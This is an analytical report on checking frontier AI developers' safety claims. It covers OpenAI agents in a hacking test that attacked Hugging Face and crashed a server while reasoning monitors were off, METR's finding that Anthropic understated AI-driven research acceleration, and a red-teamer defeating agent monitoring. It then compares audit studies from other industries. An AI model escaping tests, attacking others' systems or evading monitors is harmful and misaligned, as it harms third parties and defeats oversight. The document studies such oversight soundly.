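A longer account doesn't prove that the earlier one was dishonest, since investigators usually learn more with time. But OpenAI's staff knew about the 27 June warning more than three weeks before the company's announcement, and had advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later. Whoever wrote the July announcement may not have known about these events or seen the connection, so the delay is better evidence of poor internal communication than of concealment.

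Counts of incidents are even harder to compare. The nonprofits say the number of events in reports of companies' investigations grew from dozens to hundreds and then thousands. Their figures cover several companies and include events still under investigation, while California's figure of more than 80 covers only OpenAI's tests. The L.A. Times reported that California says the full extent of the problem is still unknown.

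California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. Outsiders can compare part of this claim with the February system card, where OpenAI described a large monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex in its standard configurations. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Both statements can be true, because the February statement did not mention these evaluations. But a reader could easily have concluded from it that OpenAI monitored its most dangerous tests at least as closely as its employees' everyday coding.

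OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days investigating the attack at OpenAI's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their review is more independent than OpenAI's own account, but they could not check everything in that account.

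State officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports, and KQED identifies another gap in the law. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED concludes that this exception covers OpenAI's test, but that is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

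A report to the state would not have informed the public anyway, because California keeps these reports confidential. KQED contrasts this with the state's data-breach law, which requires companies to disclose hacks. So the victim of an attack by an AI model may have to disclose it even if the model's developer doesn't.

KQED warned in July that other developers might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, and news of one at Google DeepMind came later. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore looked worse than their rivals in July partly because they had disclosed more.

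On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Under its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers should monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The quoted passages don't include a duty to tell the public or the state what the monitoring finds. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents 18 days earlier, according to The Next Web.

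Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before release. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed. The episode shows that a developer can publicly support closing a gap in the law after it has become embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face had not noticed it.

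### METR's review of Anthropic

An evaluator with inside access can check claims that outsiders can't verify from published documents. METR had worked inside Anthropic before. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

METR's later review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves a company less time to study each model before the next arrives. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came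 from AI's help with the research.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it had understated the acceleration. This is the clearest finding of inaccuracy in the four cases, because METR had seen internal evidence and was not a competitor, a campaigner or a party to a lawsuit. But Anthropic may have misjudged the trend rather than hidden it. The pace of research is also hard to measure, and METR's estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing research questions, could be slower.

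Readers cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers, which is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that makes research twice as fast. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic did let METR's unfavourable conclusion appear, so readers can see that the two disagreed.

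Charnock and colleagues propose rules for this situation. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text, so the developer could not delete a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR's readers do know that much of the best evidence is missing, while readers of a developer's own redacted report usually cannot find out whether it is.

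Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. A company files an S-1 with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

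The filing and METR's assessment both describe a pace that had become fast enough to matter, but they differ on how much AI had already contributed. METR estimated a speed-up that was under way and attributed most of it to AI. Anthropic's filing places AI's contribution mainly in the future, although Anthropic must have observed the "overall rate of progress" it mentions. Investors who read only the filing could reasonably think that current models had sped up research less than METR believed.

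The policy treats observed and expected acceleration the same way, so the difference did not affect whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but it does affect how to judge the August report. If current models had already caused most of a twofold speed-up, the report omitted something that was happening inside the company. If most of the acceleration was still to come, the report's forecast looked too low three months later. The redacted evidence might show which description is more accurate.

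The timing suggests that METR's assessment may have prompted the change in Anthropic's public position, but the share sale or new internal results could also have done so. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing of this kind, so it had a separate reason to describe its position carefully.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

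On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Outside evaluators rely on such researchers for information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

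Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes speaking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against employees who criticise the company. To decide between them, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. No outside body has published a review of that evidence, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI's statement was inaccurate.

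The three researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety inside the company. They were well placed to know their colleagues' concerns, but they had a personal stake in the dispute. Outsiders would find it hard to observe a fall in internal disagreement, because employees who keep quiet leave no record. An anonymous survey repeated over time, or the number of concerns staff raised through internal channels, would be better evidence than the letter.

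If the fear is justified, outsiders will find it harder to check what OpenAI publishes. Charnock and colleagues list interviews, meetings and messages with staff among the main ways an evaluator working inside a company can gather information. An employee who thinks a badly judged message could lead to dismissal will probably send the evaluator fewer messages, even if the company has promised full access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has committed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

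A written agreement could prevent some of these disputes by stating in advance what staff may share and how evaluators must handle it. Charnock and colleagues recommend such terms, though mainly to protect the developer's secrets and the evaluator's independence. Employees need the same certainty, because SB 53 protects those who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but does not list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who speaks to a private evaluator may therefore have less protection than one who goes to the government.

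### Why the cases cannot give a rate of inaccuracy

In each case, outsiders depended heavily on information that the developer controlled. The Midas Project compared documents that OpenAI had published, and Anthropic gave METR its data and then decided what readers could see. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it detected the attack on its own systems, but nearly everything the public knows about the months before the attack came from OpenAI.

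The disputes are also mostly about omissions, emphasis and the meaning of words. No outsider showed that a developer had invented a test result. Invented results may be rare, or they may be much harder to discover than an ambiguous sentence or an attack on another company.

Journalists and watchdogs write about a developer's safety statement when they have a reason to doubt it, and seldom report that an ordinary claim in a system card turned out to be correct. The share of inaccurate statements among well-known cases therefore depends on how outsiders find cases as well as on how often developers are wrong, so these disputes do not show that developers' safety statements are usually inaccurate.

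The numbers in this example are invented. Two industries each publish 1,000 statements that somebody could check.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate statements | 50 | 200 |
| Inaccurate statements that become public cases | 20 | 10 |
| Accurate statements that become public cases | 10 | 10 |
| Inaccurate share of public cases | 67% | 50% |
| Inaccurate share of all statements | 5% | 20% |

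Industry B makes four times as many inaccurate statements as Industry A, but Industry A looks worse in the news because outsiders discover 40 percent of its inaccurate statements and only 5 percent of Industry B's. AI developers probably also differ in the share of their errors that outsiders discover. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents, admit evaluators to their offices and attract constant press coverage, so outsiders have more chances to catch their errors than to catch those of a developer that publishes almost nothing.

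To estimate how often developers' statements are inaccurate, researchers would have to choose statements at random from many developers' documents, and a checker would need enough access to test each one. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen statements proved inaccurate, the true rate would probably be between about 2 and 11 percent. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of this evidence if auditors randomly chose which procedures to test and published how many they checked.

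## What studies of disclosure and inspection outside frontier AI found

Nobody has checked a random sample of AI developers' safety statements, and no regulator has assigned oversight to developers at random, which would be the surest way to measure its effects. Researchers have come much closer to such tests in older industries, where they have studied hundreds of factories or thousands of workplaces and sometimes taken their own measurements.

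### Voluntary disclosure under threat

The Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit backed by large investors, asks companies each year about their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks they face from climate change. Companies don't have to answer. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied which S&P 500 companies answered publicly.

A company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed a climate resolution against it or against another company in its industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even on companies in industries that the proposed rules would not have covered.

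If AI developers react the same way, California's lawsuit against OpenAI could change what Google and Meta publish. Counting the companies that regulators have questioned would then understate the regulators' influence. Comparing examined developers with others would also be a less reliable way to measure the effect of an examination, because the others would have changed their behaviour too.

Reid and Toffel's study supports the theory that companies disclose more when they expect a law, but it is not an experiment. Activists choose which companies to target, and states tend to threaten high-emission industries with regulation. Companies in those industries may have other reasons to discuss the climate. The study also measured whether companies disclosed, not whether their answers were accurate.

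Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for violations they reported.

The link with enforcement may arise partly because the EPA inspects facilities it already suspects, and these have more violations to report. But in a second study, published in 2011, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less afterwards, and the improvement suggests that this reduction was justified.

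AI developers have faced the threat of enforcement with little protection for disclosing problems. State attorneys general used OpenAI's own account of its tests against it, and no law gives a developer immunity for reporting that its model escaped. The EPA's experience suggests that increasing enforcement alone would produce some more reports, but developers would report more if they knew in advance how regulators would treat them.

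### Water suppliers that had to write to their customers

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking water rules. Larger suppliers had to mail the report directly, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups before and after the requirement began.

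Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring suppliers to mail reports to customers reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project gives a reduction of 40 to 57 percent for severe health violations. Regulators were already supposed to know about the violations, so the main change was that customers learned of them too.

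In a nationwide study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) again found that disclosure reduced violations. They also checked whether suppliers had fixed the problems customers would notice while letting less visible violations increase, and found no evidence of this. The reduction did not depend on customers' political or demographic characteristics.

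However, official counts of violations are incomplete. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 14 states had failed to report, or had misreported, 26 percent of health-based violations and 84 percent of violations of testing requirements. Comparing large suppliers with small ones removes errors that affect both groups equally, but it doesn't help if large suppliers became more careful about what they recorded once they knew their customers would read it.

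These studies give some reason to expect that publishing safety information can change how a company behaves, as well as what it writes. But a water report compares measured contaminants with legal limits, so a reader can see a violation without any expertise. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk but sets no limit for readers to compare the results with. A bank that buys access to an AI model can switch suppliers more easily than a household can switch water companies, but it may not be able to tell which model is safer.

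### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant normally chooses the auditor and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half under new rules:

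- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

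The engineers also visited some plants under the old rules, where auditors had not been told to expect these visits. The auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Many auditors had probably not taken all the samples, since audits usually cost less than collecting and analysing them.

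Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. A few very high readings also affect the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent.

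The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence that paying auditors by accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped when these payments began. The new rules did not lead more plants to submit an audit. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants under the new rules submitted nothing, even though the state could close a plant for this.

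The regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the evaluation.

Under Illinois's law on frontier AI, each large developer will hire its own auditor, which was also the weakness of Gujarat's old system. The risk may be smaller in AI, where evaluators are few and depend on their reputations. METR worked with Anthropic and still published a conclusion that the company would not have liked. But METR needed Anthropic to give it access, and an evaluator that wants access again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all large developers contribute to.

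### How inspectors choose whom to visit

During the same two years, many of the same researchers tested whether Gujarat's regulator needed more inspections or better-chosen ones. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 960 plants, half of which received about twice as many inspections as usual. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance improved only slightly.

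The researchers think this was because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though officials had poor information about each plant's pollution. Better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

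The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries and put those with the highest injury rates on a list for inspection. Many local offices had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software chose some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare workplaces the software chose with those it did not. According to the paper's online appendix, the sample contains 16,141 entries, with some workplaces listed in more than one year.

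Each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction, so an average workplace would have had about 27 over the same period without an inspection.

The effect is less certain than these numbers suggest. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that the researchers' preplanned analysis found only 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection over four years, a 4 percent reduction that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That analysis did not adjust for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, which probably explains part of the difference.

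Inspections still look worthwhile on the lower estimate. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, which is roughly $4,250 per injury prevented on the lower estimate and about $1,400 on the higher one.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. OSHA has not tried either method, so these figures are predictions from past data.

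OSHA's lists and the study both rely on employers' own injury reports. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that choosing companies by injury rate sends inspectors to many that follow the rules and misses others that under-report injuries or have dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. AI regulators, who also rely on companies' own reports, have the same problem.

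OSHA had a partial solution that AI regulators could copy. It checked the records of a random sample of employers and imposed large fines for inaccurate survey answers. According to Johnson and colleagues, it also added some workplaces to its inspection lists because they had not answered the survey or had reported very few injuries. The European Commission could similarly ask a developer that has reported no incidents how it looks for them.

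### New York City's hiring-tool law

The closest evidence from AI itself comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

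The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if a tool recommends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law does not forbid a ratio that low.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that any particular employer had broken the law, although the low numbers look like widespread lawbreaking.

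The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters merely take the score into account, and it doesn't have to publish that decision or tell the city. An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, use one that the law doesn't cover, or be breaking the law.

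The share of covered employers that comply cannot be calculated without knowing how each employer uses its tool, which checking more websites would not reveal. If the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, the 18 audits would mean that 90 percent of those covered had published one. If it covered 200, the figure would be 9 percent.

This discretion may also have skewed the published audits toward good results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law did not cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished. Economists' models of disclosure predict this kind of selection when outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has anything to report.

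City officials did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors could not confirm these cases because they, too, had to guess which tools the law covered.

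The department mostly waited for complaints, but few job applicants know that software has scored them, and fewer still know that the employer should have published an audit. A person harmed by an AI model's hidden flaw would be similarly unlikely to know that there was something to complain about.

Laws on frontier AI avoid some of this confusion by setting numerical thresholds. A missing training-data summary, for example, is a likely breach, because the EU requires one for nearly every general-purpose model. Near the thresholds for stricter duties, it is harder to tell whether a developer that disclosed nothing was required to, because developers often keep their training compute secret. The European Commission's list of models with systemic risk should help, but California has no such list.

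Companies covered by a numerical threshold still have discretion over how the rules apply to them. OpenAI decided for itself whether GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to require extra safeguards, much as a New York employer decides how much its recruiters rely on a score. Developers should at least have to publish such decisions and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can tell why a developer has disclosed nothing.

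### What transfers to frontier AI

The small number of frontier AI developers is the biggest obstacle to repeating these studies with them. Suppose a regulator randomly assigned 6 of 12 developers to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. If four developers under the old system then made a false report and none under the new system did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. Even an effect this large would miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Much smaller effects, like the 9 percent that Johnson and colleagues found, would be impossible to detect.

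Having so few developers also makes some of the lessons about targeting less important. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, so they gain a lot from choosing well. The EU's AI Office has far too few past cases to train a prediction model, but it could examine all of the dozen or so leading developers, so its harder choice is what to examine inside each company.

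Repeating a random share of measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would suit this task well. If a system card reported 50 test results, five of them false, and a second evaluator repeated ten chosen at random, the evaluator would have a 69 percent chance of repeating at least one false result. With only one false result, the chance would be 20 percent, but the developer would not know in advance which tests the evaluator would choose. The method works only for tests that give similar results when repeated, and it would not reveal a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for.

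Developers change their models quickly, which makes old records less useful. OSHA's 2008 list relied on injuries from 2006, and a two-year-old record of an AI developer would describe models that it has probably replaced. However, an AI model is easier to retest than an industrial plant, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its test setup. Gujarat's engineers had to measure a plant days after the auditor had left.

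A more basic problem is that the effect of oversight on rare harms is hard to measure. Johnson and colleagues could measure a small effect because the workplaces they studied had so many injuries. If oversight reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 9 percent, a count of catastrophes would not show it. Regulators would have to count warning signs instead, such as models escaping from tests. But developers with better monitoring will find more of these, so a rise in reported escapes after a new law could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that companies had started looking for escapes.

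The Gujarat audit trial applies best to frontier AI because the conflict of interest is the same. An auditor that needs a company's approval for its next contract has a reason to please the company, whether it measures pollution or tests AI models. The size of the effect would probably differ, since frontier AI evaluators are more visible than Gujarat's auditors and may already be more honest.

It is less certain that more truthful reports would make AI developers behave more safely. Gujarat's plants had good reason to fear an honest audit, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. No frontier developer has yet faced a comparable penalty over a dangerous model.
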